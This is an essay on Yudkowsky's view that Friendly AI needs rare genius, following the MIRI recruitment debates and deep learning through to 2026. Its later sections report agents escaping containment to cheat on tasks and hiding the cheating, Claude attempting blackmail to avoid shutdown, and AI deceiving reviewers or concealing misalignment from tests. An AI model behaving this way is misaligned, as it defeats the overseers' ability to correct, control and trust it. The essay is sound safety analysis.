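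Suppose, for illustration, that rivals who ignore safety would produce a safe AI 1 per cent of the time. A team that finishes its theory would produce one 90 per cent of the time but has only a 5 per cent chance of finishing first. The overall chance of a safe AI is then about 5.5 per cent. If hurrying raises the team's chance of winning to 40 per cent, it improves the overall chance of a safe AI as long as the rushed design would be safe more than about 12 per cent of the time. Legg thought partial work on safety could be worth a good deal, while Nesov and Yudkowsky thought it was worth almost nothing. They therefore disagreed about the race mostly because they disagreed about how wide the range of safe designs is.

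The team in this example could also give up on winning and persuade its rivals to take more care. If that raised the rivals' own chance from 1 to 6 per cent, the team would do slightly better than by finishing the theory and racing. Goertzel suggested something similar in the same thread. He wrote that if a practical project made the breakthrough, people who had thought deeply about the theory would be well placed to guide its next steps. Nesov agreed that persuading the leading project to let a safety team in would turn it into a Friendly AI project. To do this, the institute would need people other researchers listened to, as well as people who could solve the problem.

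### Confidence and track record

Phil, the commenter who feared Yudkowsky's overconfidence, also put his objection in terms of expected value. He allowed that Yudkowsky had a good chance of making good decisions. But when Yudkowsky was wrong, Phil thought, he was more likely than most other candidates to forge ahead and not listen. For example, a gifted builder might design correctly half the time but run 80 per cent of his wrong designs. In a hundred cases he would get 50 successes and 40 disasters. A less gifted builder might design correctly only 30 per cent of the time but run only 20 per cent of his wrong designs, for 30 successes and 14 disasters. If a disaster is as bad as a success is good, the less gifted builder is the better choice.

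Another commenter, Anna, asked Phil what he expected to happen if Yudkowsky vanished, and Phil said he hadn't assigned any probabilities. The question matters because the less gifted builder stops in the remaining 56 cases, and that is an advantage only if nobody more reckless carries on. Phil's point is still useful as advice on hiring, because a team that will rely on a proof needs people who will keep looking for flaws in it.

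In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, questioned the institute's record. He saw few impressive achievements or endorsements, thought that people who claimed unusual skill at reasoning should have succeeded at something outsiders could check, and recommended against donating. He also thought that an AI built to maximise a supposedly Friendly goal would be extremely dangerous even if experts had approved the theory. This is a problem for Yudkowsky's argument, because if one mistake is fatal, replacing good builders with superb ones may still leave the risk far too high.

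In the comments under the institute's 2009 call for visiting fellows, readers had already questioned Yudkowsky's record and asked why he had not published the mathematics of his "timeless decision theory", an account of rational choice. He said that finishing his book on rationality mattered more. When one reader pointed out that most donors weren't experts and had little except status to judge by, Yudkowsky conceded that this was fair but kept his priorities.

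Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, accepted much of Karnofsky's criticism of how it had been run. In *Building toward a Friendly AI team*, published in June 2012, he listed nine months of improvements, including a donor database, a strategic plan and an office where staff worked together. The institute was still hiring a professional bookkeeper. These changes were sensible, but they did not improve the institute's research record.

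### Recruiting at medal level

Under the 2009 call, one commenter suggested looking for people at Google, Intel, IBM and DARPA, the American military's research agency. "Not nearly high-end enough," Yudkowsky replied. He wanted winners of mathematics and programming olympiads, other young superstars, and older ones with experience, with as much variety of genius as he could fit into a very small group. He said the professional skills he needed didn't exist yet, so he couldn't advertise for them and had to look for talent and speed of learning. A doctoral student answered that he had met plenty of superstars at Google too, and had found that being quick at small problems didn't necessarily carry over to research, which requires seeing analogies between theories and guessing which direction will be fruitful.

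Muehlhauser based a plan on this standard. Members of the Friendly AI team would need mathematical ability "probably at the IMO medal-winning level" (the IMO is the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students). They also had to be trustworthy, because most of the work would concern AI designs that could be dangerous if other people obtained them. They had to be altruistic, hard-working, unusually rational, and committed enough to turn down offers from hedge funds or Google. Muehlhauser thought the number of people on Earth who met all the criteria "may be very close to 0".

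One commenter estimated that the olympiad yields fewer than 500 candidates a year. If each of the five other traits occurred independently in one medallist in ten, the institute would find one suitable person about every 200 years. If each occurred in one in three, it would find about two a year. Muehlhauser therefore proposed to make what he called "superhero mathematicians". The institute would find people with enough mathematical ability, which he considered the hardest trait to change, and train them in rationality and AI risk. It would then select the most committed and give the best of them a three-month trial. So by 2012 the institute thought it could teach much of what its researchers needed, and it kept the fixed bar mainly for mathematics.

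In *Reaching young math/compsci talent*, from the same month, Muehlhauser explained that he was looking for young people because they were more open to radical ideas, less settled in careers and, he believed, better at inventing new mathematics. His projects included a summer programme for gifted school students, at a cost of about $30,000, and printing the opening chapters of Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction cheaply in Taiwan for university mathematics departments. A reader asked whether he would turn away the physicist Edward Witten, then 60, and Muehlhauser said obviously not. Another reader quoted a 1988 review by the psychologist Dean Simonton, who found that mathematicians' output peaks around 30 but that the average quality of a contribution doesn't fall with age. The same reader then recalled once citing studies that favoured the middle-aged.

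One reader asked what young programmers should do to qualify to work with the institute. Muehlhauser replied that it needed lots of help besides elite mathematicians, and gave a colleague's address.

Commenters under *Building toward a Friendly AI team* doubted the value of olympiad medals. A science olympiad medallist recalled the questions as quite easy and said that two former teammates were studying medicine "to make money". A mathematics gold medallist had hardly used the subject since university and thought the medal no longer predicted much. Muehlhauser pointed out that he had written medal-winning *level* and did not require a medal. A defender of the plan asked for a better predictor of raw ability, and somebody suggested original research. The reply was that few teenagers have done any, and that an adviser has often planned the research of those who have.

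Paul Christiano, a silver medallist and research associate of the institute, gave the best defence of contests. He thought they missed many able people but produced fewer false positives than almost any other outside sign available before a research career begins. He described himself as a very marginal medallist. His argument is a reasonable case for using contests to decide whom to talk to first, but it doesn't show that Friendly AI needed skill at timed problems with known answers. Yudkowsky's own complaint was that nobody had yet stated the problem precisely.

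Another commenter raised a more worrying problem. Muehlhauser seemed to be planning a team of one philosophical thinker of Yudkowsky's type and a group of mathematicians, and the commenter asked how the others would catch that one person's mistakes. The commenter thought the institute shouldn't build the team if it couldn't find a second such person. By Yudkowsky's own argument, this objection should have counted heavily, because even a correct proof would not reveal an error in the definition of Friendliness.

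### A few geniuses or many researchers

Yudkowsky defended small teams on more general grounds in his 2013 paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Its section "Returns on Population" argues that science scales "ludicrously poorly" with the number of scientists. The world had vastly more scientists after 1970, yet Yudkowsky saw no more change between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. An extra decade therefore seemed worth much more than extra people. He suggested that discoveries may have to come one after another, or that a field may have to wait for its older generation to die. In a 2011 debate with Hanson, he had said that AI needed bright enough researchers who were free to work without producing a progress report every two years, and that he wasn't very afraid of the government getting there first.

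Chris Hallquist disputed this in November 2013, in *Lone Genius Bias and Returns on Additional Researchers*. He agreed that doubling the number of researchers rarely doubles the speed of research, but thought Yudkowsky had exaggerated, and that people generally give individuals too much credit for scientific progress. Some people credit Einstein with inventing the atomic bomb, which took a project of more than 100,000 people. Nobel prizes increasingly go to two or three winners at once, and single-author scientific papers have nearly disappeared. Hallquist thought science needs more people because its problems are getting harder.

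Both men could explain steady progress by a growing number of scientists. If the number rises tenfold and the rate of discovery stays the same, either the added scientists contributed nothing, or the problems became ten times harder and the extra work made up for it. If the number had stayed fixed, progress would have continued as before in the first case and slowed to a tenth in the second. We can't tell which case is true from Yudkowsky's comparison of two forty-year periods. The comparison is also weak evidence about genius, because if discoveries must come in sequence, a brilliant team has to wait for them too.

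Hallquist's evidence doesn't apply neatly to Friendly AI either. The Manhattan Project employed thousands of people after physicists had worked out what to build, and most of the fields he had in mind were old ones whose easy discoveries had already been made. One commenter noted that progress in logic seemed only a little harder than in 1940, and progress in psychology perhaps easier. Friendly AI was a new and tiny field, so a few good people might well have made quick progress on it, though that doesn't mean they could have finished the work.

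Muehlhauser largely agreed with Hallquist about who would build AGI. He suspected that the easiest route was to throw people and computing power at the problem until a "Kludge AI" stumbled into improving itself, and he thought Google, China or the American National Security Agency might succeed this way within 35 years. He hoped that philosophical insight could lead to AGI sooner. Hedge funds and Google didn't select for philosophical ability, so the institute, by now renamed MIRI, and its allies might gather a surprisingly large share of the best people. A reader asked why MIRI should be any better than IBM at recognising such ability. MIRI had less evidence to judge it by than it had for mathematical ability, where it could at least look at medals.

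In a discussion with Karnofsky, recorded in Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky said that civilisation wasn't handling AI friendliness and that MIRI's mission was to "just go do it". MIRI planned to gather people who could map out the theoretical problems that had to be solved to build a Friendly AI, and to find the money to pay them. Weeks later, Muehlhauser told Hallquist that MIRI probably wouldn't build most of a Friendly AI itself, and that it was publishing safe research for others to use. The two plans were compatible if MIRI supplied the theory and a larger organisation built the AI. But MIRI would not choose that organisation's staff, who, by Yudkowsky's argument, had to understand the theory before they ran anything.

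## How the claims have fared since deep learning, 2012 to 2026

### The top researchers arrive

The breakthrough that Yudkowsky had allowed for came within four years. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, and two of his students won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. They used deep learning, which trains many-layered networks of artificial neurons on large numbers of examples. Google hired Hinton in 2013 and a year later bought DeepMind, a London company that Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman had founded in 2010 to build general intelligence. AGI no longer lacks first-rate researchers. Hinton and Hassabis have since won Nobel prizes, and Hinton shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Yann LeCun.

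Legg fits Yudkowsky's account less neatly. He belonged to the small AGI field of 2008 and had suggested its name to Goertzel. Yudkowsky could count him as an exception, but he co-founded one of the laboratories that brought the top people into the field. What one or two conference attendees did next mattered more than the average ability of the group.

Norvig, whom Yudkowsky had used as a yardstick, co-wrote *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023) with Agüera y Arcas. They argued that chatbots such as ChatGPT had achieved the most important parts of AGI. Earlier systems did the tasks that engineers had trained them for, while the new ones could attempt almost anything a person can put into words, including tasks they learned from a few examples in the prompt. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compared the chatbots to ENIAC, the 1945 machine that people now recognise as the first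 general-purpose electronic computer despite its faults. Marcus replied in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023) that Marvin Minsky had once expected a summer's work to solve computer vision. Much of this dispute was about what counts as AGI, since the models of 2023 were general but could not do the full range of human intellectual work.

### What they made of the danger

Being able to build AI did not make researchers quick to see its dangers. Legg already ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century in a 2011 interview. Hinton had worked on neural networks for decades before he left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the risks. He said then that he had until recently thought human-level AI was thirty to fifty years away. LeCun has for years dismissed the fear that AI could cause human extinction. In 2011 Legg had a much smaller reputation than the other two,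 but he had spent years thinking about what a general machine would do, and that seems to have mattered more for recognizing the risks.

In an open letter of October 2026 to researchers at the leading AI companies, Bengio (2026) wrote that he had played down his colleagues' warnings because he couldn't face the thought that his life's work might do harm. He called this "motivated reasoning". He used to tell himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that other people would fix it in time. He changed his mind because of ChatGPT, ten years after the deep learning breakthrough.

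This is strong evidence against the hope, which Yudkowsky relied on heavily in 2008, that anyone able enough to build AGI would also be able enough to slow down. Bengio was able enough, but he stopped only after a product launch. Understanding the danger did not make others slow down either. Bengio wrote that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had given speeches much like his own at the UN Security Council, yet their companies went on racing. He blamed shareholders, profit, and each company's belief that it alone would use the technology morally. He asked staff at these companies who put safety first to leave.

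Norvig had known about Friendly AI for years, because the third edition of the textbook he wrote with Stuart Russell cites Yudkowsky on the subject. But when he and Agüera y Arcas discussed the risks of AGI, they asked who would benefit and who would be harmed, and did not discuss losing control of it. They doubted that superintelligent abilities could suddenly emerge. A test of five-digit sums, for example, makes progress look abrupt because small models get every answer wrong. If the test includes shorter sums and gives partial credit, the scores rise gradually. That is a good point about measurement, but a system that improves gradually can still end up beyond anyone's control.

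Recognising a danger does not supply the precise theory that Yudkowsky asked for. In September 2026, Bengio said that the companies admitted catastrophic risks but offered "no convincing technical solutions" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). The next month, he and Hinton backed a letter calling for an international AI regulator and for companies to make AI security breaches public (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*).

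In Bengio's technical proposal, as Fortune (2026) described it, a core model with no agenda would only make honest predictions about the world, and engineers would build more capable systems on top of it or use it to oversee other companies' agents. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to develop the design. Critics doubt that it would work in practice or arrive in time. The newcomers raised the level of concern, and at least one of them, Bengio, is working on the kind of design Yudkowsky wanted, but he began about a decade after the field took off.

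### Sharing partial successes

Yudkowsky also forecast that a community would accumulate hacks until it produced something that worked but that nobody understood. Language models came about in much this way. In 2017, Google researchers working on translation published the transformer, the network design behind most of today's models. OpenAI adopted it, and laboratories copied one another's improvements. Engineers set up a network with billions of adjustable numbers, and an automatic procedure called gradient descent repeatedly changes those numbers to improve the network's predictions. The resulting abilities come from this process, and no engineer wrote them into the program. This history also fits fairly well with James Miller's expectation that AGI would grow out of gradual improvements at companies like Google.

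In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of 43 points about why he expected AI to kill everyone, Yudkowsky complained that people had no idea what was going on inside AI models. Paul Christiano, who ran an alignment research group, replied the same month in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He thought Yudkowsky was too pessimistic about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, and mostly ignorant of the state of the field. Researchers can now trace some of what a model is doing, but they still can't identify its goals by looking inside it, which is what Yudkowsky cared about.

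Yudkowsky was less accurate about where the danger would come from. In 2008 he thought that single projects were harmless and only the "mob" was dangerous. Today a leading model costs so much to train that only a few companies can afford one, and they keep many of their methods secret. Bengio described to the Security Council agents that had escaped their containment to cheat on tasks, altered their answers to hide the cheating, and launched coordinated cyberattacks. Individual companies had built these agents. The mob supplied the ideas, but a government that wanted to intervene would know which companies to approach.

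Christiano noted that Yudkowsky had often expected real AI to come from a small group instead of a large industry. The 2008 post has held up better than that expectation, because it credited the wider community with most of the progress.

Yudkowsky also predicted in the post that the community would have about as much control over its AI as natural selection had over people. Christiano thought animal breeding was a better comparison, because developers can choose what to reward. He expected that humans bred for friendliness and obedience would be friendly and obedient across the present range of human behaviour, and that the process would break down only far beyond it. Today's models partly support his view. Companies have trained them to follow instructions and refuse many harmful requests, which is more specific than anything evolution achieved. But the agents that broke out had also received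 instructions, so developers' control is still inadequate, though much better than Yudkowsky predicted.

### From intelligence to a habit of thought

Yudkowsky described the missing quality differently in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a dialogue for MIRI in which a computer security expert named Coral explains her work to a philanthropist named Amber. Coral's first example is a program that accepts a kilobyte of input, so it has about 10^2400 possible inputs. If 10^100 of them make it misbehave, a random input has a 1 in 10^2300 chance of causing trouble, and ordinary use will almost certainly never trigger the problem. An intelligent attacker who understands the program may quickly find an input that does. Yudkowsky thought a powerful AI's search for plans would put the same kind of pressure on any weakness in its design.

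Coral says many programmers have "ordinary paranoia", meaning they imagine attacks and block them. To protect a file of passwords, such a programmer might encrypt it and hide the key, then encrypt that key and hide the new one. If a thief had an independent one in ten chance of finding each of seven keys, he would get them all once in ten million attempts. But a thief who can read the whole disk gets all seven at once. It is better to store only a scrambled form of each password, which the computer can compare with what a user types but can't turn back into the password. Then the designer doesn't have to assume that nobody will read the file.

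Coral calls the rarer skill a defence against mistakes in one's own assumptions. Her example from AI is a system that might suddenly improve itself overnight. A designer with this skill makes the system stop after a fixed amount of improvement and wait for a programmer's approval, rather than trying to guess how fast it could improve.

This is a more useful account of the bar than a ranking of minds by how formidable they seem. Coral says it doesn't matter whether the designer has an IQ of 140 and the enemy 160 if the system has no way to misbehave. The account also explains how Bengio could be brilliant and still go years without examining the assumption that others would fix things. But Yudkowsky still thought that few people qualify. Coral suspects that many people will prove unable to think this way. When Amber asks how someone with the talent could train it, Coral offers little beyond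 advice that she says is "probably not going to work".

Amber suspects that the difference is only one of degree, and some readers agreed with her. In the password example, somebody had to invent the scrambling trick, but any competent programmer can now look it up, which suggests that rare insight need not stay rare. The sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, deals with systems so new that their builders must invent their own best practices, and Yudkowsky put AGI in that class. Such a project would need at least one person with the rare skill, and colleagues sensible enough to listen.

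### Whether geniuses can be hired

At the end of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky returned to the question of hiring and wrote that nobody could pay "legible geniuses" from other fields $5 million apiece and expect great alignment work. He argued that they had chosen fields where their talent would show and had proved themselves where results quickly reveal who is right, so they might not do as well without that feedback. He also thought that neither they nor the people paying them could tell good alignment work from bad. He conceded that gifted people in their twenties who had done the reading had a better chance than a random passer-by. He saw a little more hope in offering large rewards for good work already done, and keeping these separate from advance payments to people who might do good work later.

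He then proposed that a core alignment researcher must be able to write the list of dangers from scratch, unprompted. Nobody else had written one, so he concluded that humanity had only one such researcher.

Christiano thought the test measured the wrong thing, and that other researchers hadn't written the list because they didn't consider it especially helpful. His group's report on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to reveal what it knows, described at least ten difficulties as serious as those on Yudkowsky's list, which left out about half of them. A commenter added that nobody would require a climate researcher to have discovered global warming independently. The test does seem much too narrow, since it would have excluded Yudkowsky's best-informed critics and it selects for people who write long lists. The closing section of MIRI's revised version of the essay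 omits both the test and the passage on geniuses.

The remark about feedback has held up better. Christiano agreed that people could build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so market success would not show who understood the problem. He also agreed that many alignment projects avoided the key difficulties because researchers drift towards whatever is tractable. But he thought Yudkowsky had judged the problem's difficulty largely by his own failure to solve it. He argued that society had spent very little effort on alignment, and that MIRI would probably have failed at most problems that established fields routinely solve.

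Yudkowsky's record matters because so much of the bar rests on his judgement. Garfinkel (2022), in *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, warned against giving that judgement extra weight. Yudkowsky had once predicted near-term extinction from nanotechnology, and had expected his own team to develop AGI before 2010. The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied that a mixed record comes with breaking new ground, and that most people with clean records had never made any large claims. Garfinkel answered that someone can be an unusually original thinker without giving reliable probabilities. He also admitted that he had picked his examples to show the negative side and had not done enough to defend his overall conclusion.

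Both men can be right, and the distinction applies to the 2008 post. Yudkowsky noticed early that top researchers might move into AGI in large numbers without understanding its safety, which was original and largely correct. His claim that almost nobody could do the safety work is closer to a probability estimate, and his record gives him no special authority on those. People were still linking to the post in arguments long afterwards, including in a comment under Garfinkel's critique and two others in August 2025.

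### Stopping until people are smarter

By 2024 MIRI had given up on finding enough of the right people in time. Malo Bourgon, its new chief executive, wrote in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that the alignment field was very unlikely to progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. MIRI made public communication and policy its main work because it had become relatively more hopeful about governments agreeing to a very long halt to frontier AI. That December, MIRI called an extinction-level catastrophe "extremely likely" without such a halt.

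Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the case to a general audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argued that any superintelligence built with methods like today's would kill everyone, whoever built it. Their reason was that developers grow these systems instead of designing them, and so can't choose the systems' goals. They called for an international ban on building superintelligence, with monitoring of the chips that training requires. They also proposed using the delay to enhance human intelligence, in the hope that smarter people could solve alignment.

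Enhancement is the logical conclusion of the standard set in 2008. If the problem demands more ability than anyone alive has, a society that wants to solve it must produce abler people or wait for them. But the book's proposal fits poorly with the 2017 dialogue. Bengio's trouble was that he did not want to know, and more intelligence might have given him cleverer reasons to carry on. Enhancement would help most if it also made people quicker to notice when they were fooling themselves, but nobody knows how to do that. A long halt would have benefits even without enhancement, because it would give ordinary researchers more time.

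Supporters of a halt need the support of the same experts whom Yudkowsky had judged inadequate. A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, published that April, observed that Hinton, Bengio and Russell had largely won the argument that the risk was real. MIRI still had to persuade technical experts that an indefinite halt was better than doing one's best at alignment, and the commenter thought other critics of the AI companies were making a stronger technical case.

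### Machines as alignment researchers

In 2008, neither side expected to use machines as researchers on Friendly AI before the problem was solved. In July 2025, experimental models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score.

Muehlhauser had built MIRI's recruitment around this level of mathematical ability, and by the end of 2026 it was probably the easiest to buy of the qualities he wanted in an alignment team. METR, which evaluates AI models, has also found that the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by the time skilled people need, has been growing rapidly. Most of these tasks are in software.

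Olympiad problems and most software tasks have checkable results, but only some parts of alignment do. Yudkowsky had asked for an exact statement of Friendliness and a proof that a design satisfies it. A machine that is good enough at mathematics might well supply the proof, and proof-checking software could then confirm that it is valid. But the statement of Friendliness, unlike an Olympiad problem, isn't supplied in advance, and the software can't check whether it describes what people actually want.

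An example with invented numbers shows why checking matters so much. Suppose an AI proposes 1,000 solutions to an alignment problem and ten of them are sound. Human reviewers accept 90 per cent of the sound ones and mistakenly accept 5 per cent of the unsound ones. They therefore accept nine sound solutions and about fifty unsound ones, so only 15 per cent of what they accept is sound. That share stays the same if the AI produces a million proposals of the same quality, but rises to 90 per cent if the reviewers mistakenly accept only 0.1 per cent of the unsound ones.

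Christiano expected reviewers to do well because, in almost every field of research, checking an idea is much easier than coming up with it. Yudkowsky had already argued in *AGI Ruin* that an AI that understands its situation can choose its outputs to deceive the people checking them. In that case, the bad proposals are no longer a random sample and may be the ones most likely to pass.

Another question is whether people can learn alignment by trial and error on weaker systems. Christiano accepted that they must succeed on the first critical try, when failure would be irreversible, but thought they could still learn from earlier failures. He expected AI to speed up alignment research before it became catastrophically dangerous. The failures have at least begun to appear early enough to study. Fortune recalled that Claude had tried to blackmail engineers in some of Anthropic's test scenarios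 to avoid being shut down. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), an interview about the International AI Safety Report that he chairs, Bengio said that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". The examples included early signs of deception and cheating. Researchers can now test remedies for these behaviors on systems that can't yet overpower people.

*Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* goes further and argues that methods that worked on GPT-3 don't have to work on GPT-5.4, because developers only have to handle the change from one model to the next. This reasonably describes how companies have managed so far, and it removes the need for a theory that covers everything in advance. The approach works as long as each failure is visible and leaves someone able to correct it.

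A commenter compared the method to living with a thief who grows cleverer each month. When the thief climbs the householder's wall, the householder thinks of another defense. Each new defense helps for a while, but the householder is relying on the thief not to make his decisive move before the next one is ready. Another commenter wrote that Anthropic's tests for hidden misalignment depend heavily on its models lacking the skill to conceal it, and that, according to the company's own reports, this assurance was weakening with newer models.
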